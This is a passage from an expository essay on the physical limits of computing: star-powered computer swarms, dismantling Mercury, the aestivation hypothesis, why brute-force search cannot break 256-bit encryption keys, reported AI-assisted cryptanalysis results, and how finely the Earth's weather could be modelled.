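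Nesting does help computers that use far more energy than the Landauer limit, if the energy per operation stays the same at every temperature. Such a computer can do more operations if it gets more work, and each shell can extract work from the same energy again. Wright calculates that five shells, at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 kelvins, could together extract work equal to 3.6 times the star's output, while a single shell can extract no more than the output itself.

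Bradbury's design belongs in this category. He assumed 10^-16 joules per operation, over 25,000 times the Landauer limit at 394 kelvins. But most of the benefit requires enormous outer shells. A shell at 10 kelvins would have a radius of about 1,550 AU. Two shells, at 1,000 and 300 kelvins, would extract about 60 per cent more work than the outer one alone. The inner shell would need less than 1 per cent as much material as the outer one, so adding it could be worthwhile if somebody could build efficient computers that run at 1,000 kelvins.

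An ideal shell at the Earth's distance extracts 93 per cent of the star's energy as work, so Bradbury's figure of 30 per cent for a single shell is a guess about how efficient the devices would be. If the computers are also ideal, a nested design can improve little on a single ideal shell.

### Seventeen minutes from side to side

Light takes about 17 minutes to cross a swarm with the radius of the Earth's orbit. The swarm could erase more than 10^50 bits before a result from one side could reach the other. A calculation in which each step needs results from the whole swarm could complete only about 32,000 steps a year.

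For comparison, signals cross a human brain in roughly a hundredth of a second. If thinking requires a similar exchange between all parts of the swarm, the swarm would think about 100,000 times more slowly than a person, and one second of human thought would take it more than a day. Each thought could draw on a vast amount of computation done locally in the meantime, but the swarm as a whole could not react to events that were over within minutes.

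Small parts of the swarm don't have this problem. Light crosses 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. A round patch that wide receives about 10^14 watts of sunlight. If it turned all of that into power for chips from early 2025, it would have nearly a trillion brain-equivalents of computing power. The whole swarm has room for about four trillion such patches. Each could be a fast mind that shares its conclusions with distant patches and waits minutes for replies, so the swarm as a whole would probably be more like a civilisation than a single mind.

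Bradbury wrote that a few compact computers might solve a limited set of problems fastest, while a Matrioshka brain would suit the largest problems. In *Re: Matrioshka Brain detail* (1999), he agreed with a correspondent that a larger brain thinks more slowly and that growth brings diminishing returns.

As in Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, the delay barely slows a search that separate groups can run independently. It matters much more for a simulation in which every region affects every other at each step, or for a decision that requires all the groups to agree. Moving the swarm outwards increases the delay faster than the total computing rate, because the delay is proportional to the radius and the rate only to its square root. At 100 AU the swarm would compute about ten times as fast as at 1 AU, but a signal would take 28 hours to cross it.

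### How much material a swarm needs

Estimates of a swarm's mass differ by a factor of nearly ten million, mostly because they assume different thicknesses. The table gives the mass of a complete swarm at 1 AU. The figure for satellites uses Turyshev's design for orbital data centres, in which the whole satellite has a mass of about 7 kilograms per square metre of solar panel.

| Type of swarm | Kilograms per square metre | Total mass (kilograms) | Comparison |
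|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest that sunlight would not blow away | 0.0008 | 2 × 10^20 | a tenth of the asteroid belt |
| Iron mirrors half a millimetre thick | 3.9 | 1.1 × 10^24 | three times Mercury |
| Satellites like Turyshev's | 7 | 2 × 10^24 | a third of the Earth |
| Material with the mass of Jupiter | 7,000 | 2 × 10^27 | Jupiter |

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) proposed the mirrors in *Eternity in six hours* to show that a civilisation could launch probes to other galaxies. They put the swarm at the distance of Mercury's orbit, where it needs much less area, so half of Mercury's mass is enough. The mirrors would concentrate sunlight on separate power plants. A computing swarm would also need chips, memory and radiators.

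They estimated that machines could take Mercury apart in 31 years and 85 days. The process starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. The panels power machines that launch rock and metal into space, factories turn the material into mirrors, and the mirrors send back more power. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that:

- a third of the captured sunlight becomes useful power on Mercury;
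- a tenth of that power goes into lifting material off the planet;
- turning the material into mirrors and placing them in orbit takes five years;
- half of the material is suitable for mirrors;
- machines do all of the work, including building more machines.

On these figures, each square kilometre of collector could lift enough material in five years to build nearly 700 more. At that rate, the sphere would be complete after about six cycles, and most of the planet would be taken apart in the last four years. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the details matter little as long as the energy from existing collectors is used to build more.

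Waste heat is one detail that does matter. The blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* points out that near the end of the disassembly, a large share of the Sun's output would go to Mercury. If all of the Sun's power became heat there, the planet's surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvins to radiate it away. No known material stays solid much above 4,000 kelvins, and most of Mercury's rock and metal melts at around 2,000.

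The time this would add depends on how fast Mercury can radiate heat. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules. If lifting the material releases an equal amount of heat at the surface, the job takes at least 50 years at a surface temperature of 4,000 kelvins, 850 years at 2,000 and about 14,000 years at 1,000. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that only a tenth of the power goes into lifting. If the rest became heat on the planet, the job could take up to nine times as long.

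The post also suggests two ways around the problem. One is to take material from asteroids, which are better sources because they have weak gravity and a lot of surface for their mass. The other, which would help even more, is to make the mirrors thinner. Mirrors of 10 grams per square metre would require only about a thousandth of Mercury, and removing that much would take about two years at 2,000 kelvins under the same assumptions. Computers are harder to make that thin, so the material for them would probably determine how long the project took.

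Dyson had imagined using a planet as large as Jupiter. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* reports that taking Jupiter apart would use 800 years of the Sun's entire output, compared with less than an hour and a half for Mercury. That power would not be available until much of the swarm had been built, and construction would probably take much longer than 1,000 years, according to the paper.

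Present technology is far from any of these. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) models a more modest swarm, orbiting Mars, that could supply as much power as humanity used in 2019, or about one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output. It suggests that construction could begin in the late 2030s and that the swarm could supply that much power by 2090, but this schedule relied partly on the first large spacecraft landing on Mars in 2024, which did not happen.

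### Waiting for a colder universe

Erasing a bit takes less energy in colder surroundings, so a civilisation might compute more in total by saving its energy until the universe is colder. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, argue that waiting could multiply the number of erasures by 10^30.

The expansion of the universe cools the microwave background, whose temperature now falls roughly exponentially. It cannot fall forever, because an accelerating universe has a horizon from beyond which no signal can reach us, and quantum theory gives this horizon a temperature of about 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvins. The background will cool to that temperature in about 1.4 trillion years. Ćirković and Radujkov concluded in *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context* that this minimum temperature rules out Dyson's hope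 that life could go on computing without limit by hibernating for longer and longer periods.

Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the energy in the Earth's mass alone, spent at the universe's final temperature, would allow more bit erasures than burning the whole observable universe today. They offer this as a possible answer to the Fermi paradox, which asks why nobody has seen signs of other civilisations. Advanced civilisations might be aestivating, or lying dormant while the universe is too warm.

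The practical gain would be much smaller than 10^30, because cold objects lose heat extremely slowly. At 10^-30 kelvins, even a civilisation that fills a supercluster of galaxies with a radius of 160 million light years would need 10^17 years to radiate away the entropy of one erased bit. Sandberg and colleagues regard 10^-8 kelvins as more realistic. Below that temperature, cooling no longer reduces errors, because quantum tunnelling flips bits at any temperature. Erasing a bit at 10^-8 kelvins takes about 270 million times less energy than at 2.7 kelvins.

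At 10^-8 kelvin, the civilisation would take more than 10^44 years to use up its energy, and nobody knows whether matter lasts that long. If protons decay after about 10^33 years, it would have to compute faster and therefore at a higher temperature, about 8 millionths of a kelvin, and the gain would be roughly 360,000-fold. Messages would take 326 million years to cross the supercluster, but Sandberg and colleagues think such delays matter little to a civilisation with nothing else to wait for.

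Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, object that a civilisation has no reason to wait. Erasing data uses up negentropy, the gap between a system's entropy and the most it could have with the same energy. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of data at any temperature.

For example, an engine running between a hot body and a cold one can power a machine that moves entropy from a computer's memory into the cold body. The machine can run until both bodies reach the same temperature. The number of bits it erases depends only on how far the bodies' total entropy was below its maximum at the start, so the temperature of the microwave background doesn't affect the number.

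Sandberg and colleagues assumed that all the entropy must go into the background. This would be true if a civilisation's stores could supply energy but not absorb entropy. But stars, planets and gas clouds are far from equilibrium with each other and can absorb a great deal of entropy.

Waiting becomes worthwhile only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and brought it to a single temperature. Then the only difference left to exploit is between that matter and the background. If the matter has heat capacity C and temperature T_R, and the background is at T, the most bits it can erase is

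N = (C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)).

For matter at 300 kelvins, a background at 0.3 kelvins allows about ten times as many erasures as one at 3 kelvins. A civilisation that used up the temperature difference straight away would lose this gain, because its matter would then cool along with the background and almost no new difference would develop. It could still postpone the wait by enclosing some background radiation in a large container and using that as another store for entropy.

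This is a strong objection to waiting, and so to aestivation as an explanation for why we see no signs of alien civilisations. It doesn't refute the claim that a civilisation could eventually perform far more erasures than the Landauer limit at 2.7 kelvins suggests, since the civilisation could still benefit from a colder universe after using everything else.

It also doesn't let a swarm around the Sun run much faster for long. Cold matter could absorb the swarm's entropy for a while without radiating it, but it would warm up, so a steady rate still depends on the surface that radiates the heat. Bennett and colleagues also warn that their calculation, like the one they criticise, treats the background as an endless reservoir and leaves out much of how an expanding universe behaves. A more realistic model might remove the advantage of waiting even in the one case where they found it.

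## Why brute force cannot break a 256-bit key

A computer powered by the Sun's entire output would need about 3 × 10^22 years to try every 256-bit key, even if testing each key required erasing only one bit. That is roughly two trillion times the age of the universe. Reversible and quantum computers could do better, but not by nearly enough to make the search practical. The calculation doesn't cover attacks that exploit a flaw in the cipher's design or steal the key.

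### Trying every key

A cipher scrambles a message according to a key, which is a secret string of bits. The most widely used cipher is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which NIST adopted in 2001. The sender and the receiver share a key of 128, 192 or 256 bits.

An attacker who can guess part of a message, such as the standard opening of a file, can use exhaustive search, or brute force, trying keys until one turns the scrambled text into the expected text. AES works on blocks of 128 bits, so about 2^128 wrong 256-bit keys would fit a single known block by chance. Three known blocks almost certainly leave only the right key, according to *Implementing Grover oracles for quantum key search on AES and LowMC* (2019).

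Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible keys. Ten bits give 1,024 keys, 20 bits give about a million, and 256 bits give about 1.2 × 10^77. An attacker who tries them one by one will, on average, find the right key halfway through, which reduces the work only as much as removing one bit from the key.

Longer keys require very little extra computation from the defender. *The Doghouse* (Schneier, 2009) reports that AES is about 40 per cent slower with a 256-bit key than with a 128-bit key. Threefish, a newer cipher, is slightly faster with 1,024-bit keys than with 256-bit keys.

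### Minutes or 10^22 years

The table shows how long three imaginary machines would take to try every key, at one step or one erasure per key.

| Machine | 128-bit key | 256-bit key | 512-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers on Earth at the Landauer limit, releasing one watt per square metre | 33 minutes | 2 × 10^34 years | 3 × 10^111 years |
| Star-powered swarm, 1.3 × 10^47 erasures per second | 3 nanoseconds | 3 × 10^22 years | 3 × 10^99 years |
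| Machine with the Earth's mass at Bremermann's limit | 4 × 10^-37 seconds | 2.4 minutes | 5 × 10^71 years |

The last machine's speed comes from Bremermann's limit, which depends on the energy contained in its mass and does not account for heat. If each of its 8 × 10^74 steps per second erased one bit at 300 kelvins, the machine would give off as much heat as 6 × 10^27 Suns and use up the energy in its entire mass in less than a trillionth of a second. It could finish the search only if it turned a whole planet into usable energy and erased almost no bits.

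The star-powered swarm is the more realistic case because its calculation includes a power supply and a surface to radiate the heat. The calculation still favors the attacker because it assumes one erasure per key, and nobody can test an AES key with so few. *Quantum-Aware Key Rank for Side-Channel Attacks evaluation* (2026) reports NIST's estimate that searching all 128-bit AES keys takes 2^143 gates, or about 33,000 per key. If each gate erased one bit, the swarm would need about 10^27 years for a 256-bit key.

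At 33,000 erasures per key, ideal computers on Earth could try every 128-bit key in about two years. With ordinary logic gates that use 10^-16 joules per operation, the same search would take more than 600 million years on the power that data centres drew in 2025. A 128-bit key is safe from brute force today mainly because real hardware is so far from the Landauer limit, whereas a 256-bit key would be safe even from ideal hardware powered by a star.

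None of the three machines could find a 512-bit key by brute force. Doubling the key length from 256 to 512 bits squares the number of possible keys, which multiplies every search time in the table by about 10^77.

### Schneier's counter and Bremermann's threshold

The security expert Bruce Schneier made a well-known version of the energy argument in 1996. He reprinted it in 2009 to mock a product that advertised a 49,152-bit key. Schneier imagined a computer that does nothing but count through all the possible keys:

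1. Changing one bit takes at least kT of energy. At 3.2 kelvins, his figure for the temperature of space, this is 4.4 × 10^-23 joules.
2. The Sun's output for a year could therefore pay for 2.7 × 10^56 changes, enough to run a 187-bit counter through all its values.
3. Thirty-two years of sunlight would be enough for 192 bits.
4. The energy of a typical supernova, leaving out its neutrinos, would be enough for 219 bits.

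He concluded that brute force would fail against 256-bit keys for as long as computers are made of matter and take up space.

A swarm around the Sun could not run at 3.2 kelvins. At the rate in the table, it could perform 4 × 10^54 erasures in a year, about 66 times fewer than Schneier calculated. This lowers his result by only six bits, from 187 to 181. Even a thousandfold error in the physics would change the safe key length by only ten bits, so the conclusion is robust.

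His wording goes too far, though. By his own figures, counting to 2^256 would take an absurd amount of energy, equal to that of about 50 billion supernovae, but it would not require anything other than matter and space.

Bremermann had used similar counts in 1962 to set a threshold for hopeless problems. He calculated that a computer with the mass of the Earth, running for as long as the Earth has existed, could process about 10^93 bits. A problem that requires more than this is called transcomputational. Examples include testing every setting of a circuit's 309 on-off inputs and trying every way to colour an 18-by-18 grid in two colours.

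By this definition, searching for a 512-bit key is transcomputational but searching for a 256-bit key is not. The threshold overstates what is feasible because it is based on a machine that never has to get rid of heat. Bremermann more usefully concluded that people would solve problems with vast numbers of possibilities through refinements and tricks, not through sheer quantity of data processing.

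### Searching without erasing

Schneier's counter doesn't have to erase anything, because subtracting one reverses each step. The cryptographer Ian Goldberg objected on a mailing list that reversible computers could use less energy than Schneier's minimum (Goldberg 2001, *septillion operations per second*).

Testing a key can be reversible too, because the machine can clear its working memory by Bennett's method instead of erasing it. The Landauer limit therefore sets no minimum energy for the search as a whole.

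Frictional heat still limits the speed of the search. Suppose a machine had the mass of the Earth and stored one bit on every atom. Each bit could flip up to 10^15 times a second, releasing kT of heat per flip at that speed and proportionally less at lower speeds. Running on the Sun's entire output at 394 kelvins, the machine could make about 6 × 10^55 flips per second, 500 million times the swarm's rate of erasure. At one flip per key, the search would still take nearly 60 trillion years.

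The rate grows only with the square root of the number of bits, so a machine with the mass of Jupiter would be 18 times faster. The assumptions about devices are rough, and they leave out errors, which would add heat. Under these assumptions, Schneier's proof fails for reversible computers, but the search remains impractical.

### Quantum search

A quantum computer can search with far fewer steps. In 1996 the computer scientist Lov Grover found an algorithm that picks out one item among N in about 0.8 × √N steps. For a 256-bit key this is about 2^128 steps, so Grover's search halves the effective length of the key.

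The algorithm starts with all the keys in an equal quantum combination. Each key has an amplitude, a number whose square is the probability that a measurement will give that key. Take a lock with only four keys, each with an amplitude of ½:

1. The computer tests all four keys at once and reverses the sign of the right one. The amplitudes are now ½, ½, ½ and −½, and their average is ¼.
2. It reflects each amplitude about the average, so that a value as far below ¼ as before ends up equally far above it. The three wrong keys go to 0 and the right key goes to 1.

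A measurement now gives the right key with certainty. With more keys, each round shifts only a little probability to the right one, so the computer must repeat both steps many times before it measures. Computer scientists have proved that no quantum algorithm can search an unstructured list substantially faster.

Grover's algorithm is hard to speed up with more machines because its rounds must run one after another. To finish ten times sooner, an attacker needs ten times as many machines for an ordinary search but a hundred times as many with Grover's algorithm, since a machine that searches a hundredth of the keys still needs a tenth of the rounds.

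Each round is also long. *Implementing Grover oracles for quantum key search on AES and LowMC* gives a circuit about 3,350 gates deep for testing 256-bit AES keys, which makes the whole search about 9 × 10^41 gates deep. *Applying Grover's algorithm to AES* (2015) estimates that the search would need 4 × 10^45 T-gates, which are especially resource-intensive on error-corrected quantum computers.

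NIST's most generous assumption is a quantum computer that performs 2^96 gates in sequence in about a thousand years, or 2.5 × 10^18 gates per second. Light would travel only about the width of an atom during each gate. One such machine would need about 10^16 years to find a 256-bit key. Finding it in a thousand years would take about 10^26 such machines.

### Flaws and stolen keys

All these calculations assume that the attacker has no better method than trying keys. A real attacker looks for a faster one. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that SIKE, a candidate for a new encryption standard, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop.

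An attacker can also target the people and programs that use the cipher instead of the cipher itself. If software makes a 256-bit key from a password of eight random lower-case letters, there are only 209 billion possible keys, about as many as for a 38-bit key. Malicious software that records keystrokes can capture the password without any search. Attackers can also exploit programming errors, and Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found such errors in several major encryption libraries.

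### What AI systems had found by December 2026

AI systems have also begun to find mathematical flaws, but none of the attacks published by early December 2026 breaks the full version of AES.

AES scrambles each block in repeated rounds, 10 for a 128-bit key. Researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to learn how much margin the cipher has. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had sped up the best attack on seven-round AES by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack requires the attacker to choose 2^105 messages and have them all encrypted with the secret key. At a trillion messages per second, collecting them would take more than a trillion years.

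Claude made much more progress against LEA, a cipher for low-power devices. The previous best attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages. Claude's attack needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer, but it doesn't work on the full cipher.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), considers ciphers like AES robust because their designers deliberately make them messy. He is more worried about public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the owner of a matching secret key can read it. These systems rely on mathematical problems whose neat structure an attacker may be able to exploit, and too few people have studied those problems to rule out better attacks.

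In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) is confident that language models won't break any established cipher. Most attacks on such ciphers rely on finding small statistical patterns in how a change to the input affects the output, and researchers have searched for these patterns for decades. That search is good evidence that known methods won't break these ciphers, but it cannot rule out a new method that would.

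The results since then fit Green's distinction. Claude had already weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages, by finding a symmetry that experts had missed in two years of review. This reduced the number of operations needed to break HAWK's smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38. In August, *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) reported that AI agents had found failures in eight published cryptographic designs. The failures were in how the designs used their underlying mathematical problems, not in the problems themselves.

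In November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on structured lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two of NIST's standards for resisting quantum computers, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about such lattices. ML-KEM already protects about 70 per cent of browser traffic to the network company Cloudflare, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

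The attack's running time grows much more slowly than exponentially, but only as the lattice's degree, a measure of its size, becomes extremely large. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the standards use degrees of 256 to 1,024, far too small for the attack to help. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers estimated that breaking even the smallest versions this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. ML-KEM delivers a 256-bit key, so trying every key would take vastly fewer operations. The panel expects the attack to improve but doesn't know whether it will become practical.

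Other results may still be secret. On 2 December three US agencies said that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", without naming the systems. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but advised businesses to adopt the newer algorithms quickly.

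### A limit on a method

A long enough key puts brute-force search beyond any physically possible computer, because doubling a computer's power lets it search keys only one bit longer. Replacing all the data centres of 2025 with an ideal swarm of computers powered by a star would increase the number of gate operations per second about 2 × 10^20 times, enough to search keys 68 bits longer. Claude's attack on 13-round LEA reduced the number of messages needed by about the same factor, through a better method rather than more hardware.

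Even the belief that a problem requires exponential search can be wrong. CIRG mentions that OpenAI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns puzzles in which many true-or-false choices must satisfy a list of short conditions. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve the hardest of these puzzles grows exponentially with the number of choices. Finding an AES key can be written as such a puzzle, but with tens of thousands of choices instead of 256, so a slightly faster method for solving the puzzle could still take longer than trying every key. No one has proved that AES has no shortcut, so the case for its security rests on 25 years of failed attacks.

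Some problems can be solved without checking every case. A circuit that adds two 160-bit numbers has 320 inputs, so testing every combination is transcomputational. But an engineer can cover all 2^320 cases with a short proof that the circuit handles each digit and each carry correctly. A superintelligence could not search through 2^256 keys, but it might find a method that doesn't require the search.

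## How closely the Earth could be modelled

A rough model of the Earth can still predict tomorrow's rain, whereas a search through half the possible keys may find nothing. Even a computer powered by a star could not model every atom on the planet. Practical models instead divide the atmosphere into cells, the smallest of which are now about a kilometre wide. With all the computing power that the Earth's heat budget allows, the cells could shrink to about 10 centimetres. Weather forecasts would improve far less, because small errors in measuring today's weather grow and ruin the forecast after about two weeks.

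### Every atom of the planet

In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025), Franco Vazza, an astrophysicist at the University of Bologna, calculated what it would take to simulate the Earth on a computer that obeys our physics. He was testing the idea that we live in a simulation, but the calculation applies equally to anyone inside this universe who wants a perfect model of the planet.

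His first version includes every detail down to the Planck length, 1.6 × 10^-35 metres:

1. The Bekenstein bound for an object with the Earth's radius and energy is 9.8 × 10^74 bits.
2. Erasing that many bits once at 2.7 kelvins releases 2.6 × 10^52 joules, about as much energy as the mass of 140,000 Suns contains.
3. Each time step needs roughly the same energy again. After about a million steps, the total equals the energy in the mass of the whole Milky Way.

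The energy figures assume that every step erases the whole memory. A reversible computer could avoid most of this, though Vazza notes that it would still have to correct errors. The memory is a more secure obstacle. Even a black hole would need about 27,000 times the Earth's mass to hold 9.8 × 10^74 bits. (Vazza's formula leaves out a numerical factor and gives about four times as much.)

However, the Earth holds far less information than the bound allows. At the temperatures inside the planet, rock and iron have an entropy of very roughly 10 bits per atom, so describing the Earth's microscopic state would take about 10^51 bits. A computer that stored one bit per atom would still need about ten times the Earth's mass to hold them.

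Vazza's low-resolution Earth needs almost the same amount of memory, 1.65 × 10^51 bits, but he derives the figure differently. Physicists have detected neutrinos with energies of about 10^17 electronvolts passing through the planet, and he argues that a simulation must resolve their wavelength, 1.2 × 10^-23 metres, or its inhabitants would notice. He then reduces the Bekenstein bound in proportion to the area of the smallest patch the simulation resolves. This step has little justification, because the bound is a count of surface patches only for a black hole.

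Erasing these bits once would take only 4.3 × 10^28 joules, which the Sun emits in two minutes, so the main problem is speed. Vazza sets the time step at 4.1 × 10^-32 seconds, the time light takes to cross one neutrino wavelength. At that step, each bit must change more than 10^31 times per simulated second. By Lloyd's formulas, a black hole with this much memory can perform at most 8 × 10^15 to 6 × 10^17 operations per bit per second, depending on its temperature. One simulated second would therefore take between 1.3 million and 100 million years. (Vazza gives the lower figure as 14 million because of an error in converting from seconds.) He estimates that keeping up with real time would take at least 10^66 watts, more than all the stars in the visible universe could supply.

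The time step is the weakest assumption. Only a neutrino's path needs steps that short, but Vazza applies them to the whole planet. He also tries 10^-20 seconds, which he says is the shortest interval anyone has measured directly. With that step, a simulated second takes from 40 seconds to about three hours, and the power falls to between 10^37 and 10^40 watts.

Simulations of molecules commonly use time steps of about 10^-15 seconds, short enough to follow vibrating atoms. At that rate, 1.65 × 10^51 bits would need about 10^66 updates per simulated second. If each update erased one bit, the star-powered swarm would take about 400 billion years to simulate one second of the Earth. Reversible computing would reduce the heat, but the gap is so large that modelling the planet atom by atom remains implausible even under much more favourable assumptions than Vazza's.

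### Detail only where it matters

Edge and Brown (2026) answered Vazza in a commentary in the same journal. They object in their post *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* that a simulation has to produce only what its inhabitants experience. A video game shows a solid wall without calculating its molecules. Nick Bostrom had made the same argument in his 2003 paper, proposing to leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and fill in small details only when somebody looks. Bostrom has since replied that critiques like Vazza's miss the point.

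Part of this objection also applies to modelling the real Earth. A model can leave out detail that doesn't affect the answer, which can enormously reduce the information it needs. In an example from his own field, Vazza says about 10^17 bits are enough to describe how the large-scale web of galaxies evolves, although the bound for the same region is 3.5 × 10^124 bits.

The other half doesn't apply to forecasting, because a forecaster has to predict the storm that actually happens, while someone inventing a world can use any thunderstorm that looks right.

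### Kilometre-scale models

Weather and climate models divide the atmosphere and oceans into cells and calculate how air, water and heat move between neighbouring cells. They can't follow anything smaller than a cell, so they use approximate formulas for its average effect. A model with cells 100 kilometres wide has to treat all thunderstorms this way, while one with cells about a kilometre wide can calculate the larger storm clouds directly.

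*Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (Klocke, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) describes the first global simulation of the full Earth system on a 1.25-kilometre grid. The model, ICON, covers the atmosphere, land, vegetation, oceans and sea ice, and the carbon that moves between them. It tracks nearly a trillion numbers and updates the atmosphere every 10 simulated seconds. On 20,480 of the processors in JUPITER, a German supercomputer, it simulated 145.7 days for each day it ran. A simulated year would therefore take two and a half days and, at those processors' maximum power, use about 840 megawatt-hours.

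Klocke and colleagues compare this with earlier records. The last column gives each model's estimated speed on the same hardware with a 1.25-kilometre grid.

| Model | Grid (km) | What it covers | Machine | Simulated days per day | Same, at 1.25 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCREAM | 3.25 | atmosphere, land | 87% of Frontier | 458 | 26 |
| NICAM | 3.5 | atmosphere, land | 26% of Fugaku | about 365 | 17 |
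| ICON, earlier version | 1.25 | atmosphere, land, ocean | 95% of LUMI | 69 | 69 |
| ICON, full Earth system | 1.25 | also vegetation and carbon | 85% of JUPITER | 145.7 | 145.7 |

The programs ran on different machines, so the last column doesn't rank them by efficiency. The ICON result comes from a test that simulated only three hours and wrote no results to disk during the run, although the group plans a run of 13 months. Even so, the speed is enough for studies covering decades. Simulating centuries becomes practical only at around 3,000 simulated days per day.

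ICON's speed depends mostly on how quickly the processors can fetch data from memory, because each number needs little arithmetic.

### From a kilometre to a tenth of a millimetre

Halving the width of the cells in all three directions multiplies their number by eight. The time step must also halve, so that a disturbance doesn't skip over a cell between one step and the next. The model then needs 16 times as much computation, which means the computation required grows with the fourth power of the resolution. Klocke and colleagues use the third power in their comparison because they keep the number of vertical layers fixed.

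JUPITER performs about 10^18 FLOP/s. The fourth-power rule implies that it could run ICON on a one-kilometre grid at about 60 simulated days per real day. The table shows how fine the grid could be at that speed with more computing power.

| Computing budget | FLOP/s | Width of a cell |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER-class supercomputer | 10^18 | 1 kilometre |
| Whole Earth, chips of early 2025 | 5 × 10^27 | 4 metres |
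| Whole Earth, ceiling for ordinary chips | 6 × 10^29 | 1 metre |
| Whole Earth, near the Landauer limit | 1.5 × 10^34 | 9 centimetres |
| Sun's output, chips of early 2025 | 3.8 × 10^39 | 4 millimetres |
| Sun's output, near the Landauer limit | 1.3 × 10^46 | 0.09 millimetres |

The two rows near the Landauer limit assume ten erasures per FLOP. Ordinary multipliers make more, so with them the cells would be 17 to 53 centimetres wide for the Earth's budget and 0.2 to 0.6 millimetres wide for the Sun's. Because the width of the cells depends on the fourth root of the budget, a tenfold error in the budget changes the width by a factor of only 1.8.

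The table also assumes that one model uses the entire budget, that each cell needs the same amount of computation as now, and that memory keeps up with the processors. Storage would not be a problem, because the nine-centimetre model would need about 10^26 bits, which roughly ten kilograms of matter could hold at one bit per atom.

Signal delay would slow the star-powered model somewhat. Sound takes about 16 hours to reach the far side of the Earth, and light takes 26 minutes to travel halfway round a swarm with the radius of the Earth's orbit. If neighbouring regions of the model ran on neighbouring parts of the swarm, the model could run at most about 37 times faster than real time. Beyond that, the signals needed to simulate sound moving between regions would have to travel faster than light.

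A grid of 0.09 millimetres would be finer than the smallest eddies in the air. Viscosity smooths out any eddy smaller than about (ν³/ε)^(1/4), where ν is the air's viscosity divided by its density, 1.5 × 10^-5 square metres per second, and ε is the rate at which turbulent motion turns into heat in each kilogram of air. At a typical rate of 0.001 watts per kilogram, the smallest eddies are about 1.4 millimetres across, and at 100 times that rate they are about 0.4 millimetres across.

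A still finer grid would add almost nothing to the calculation of airflow. The model would also still need formulas for how cloud droplets form and merge, because a typical droplet is only about 0.02 millimetres across. Living things are harder to model, and smaller grid cells would not show how a particular forest responds to drought. ICON represents all the world's vegetation with at most 11 types of plant.

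### Why errors limit forecasts

Forecasters often compare the predicted pattern of high and low pressure with the real one and treat a correlation of 0.6 as the end of useful skill. By this measure, the best forecasts were useful for 7 days in the late 1980s and for about 10 by 2019, according to Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*

Forecasts fail partly because the atmosphere is chaotic, so two almost identical states develop into different weather. In the simplest kind of chaos, the difference between them doubles at a steady rate. If it doubles every day, forecasting ten days further ahead requires starting measurements about 1,000 times more precise, and forecasting 20 days further requires them to be about a million times more precise. This kind of chaos sets no limit on how far ahead a forecast can reach, but the precision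 needed grows exponentially with the number of days.

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz found that errors grow faster in smaller structures, which is a reason to expect prediction to be even harder. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) gives a doubling time of about five days for the large-scale circulation and a few minutes for structures the size of thunderstorms. A tiny error therefore ruins the forecast of the smallest eddies almost at once, then spreads to eddies twice as large, and so on up to whole weather systems.

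*Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* explains why this gives a finite horizon. In one standard model of turbulence, each time the size halves, the time an error needs to spread to the next larger size shrinks by a factor of 2^(−2/3), or 0.63. If the last and slowest stage takes a time T, all the stages together take

T × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 2.7T,

even if the error starts in an infinitely small eddy.

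Suppose, for illustration, that the last stage takes five days and affects weather systems 5,000 kilometres across. The horizon is then 13.5 days. Measuring everything larger than about 5 kilometres perfectly would cover ten stages and give a horizon of 13.4 days. Measuring everything smaller perfectly too would add only about three hours.

The real atmosphere is less regular. The argument depends on how much energy the small eddies have compared with the large ones. Zhang and colleagues explain that if the energy falls off steeply enough towards smaller sizes, errors don't speed up and there may be no final limit. Large weather systems are close to that steep pattern, but below around 400 kilometres the energy falls off less steeply and errors do speed up.

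### Estimates of the horizon

The two-week figure is older than Lorenz's 1969 paper. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early global model doubled every five days and extrapolated from that rate. Lorenz later acknowledged that his 1969 model left out processes that affect how far ahead the weather can be predicted.

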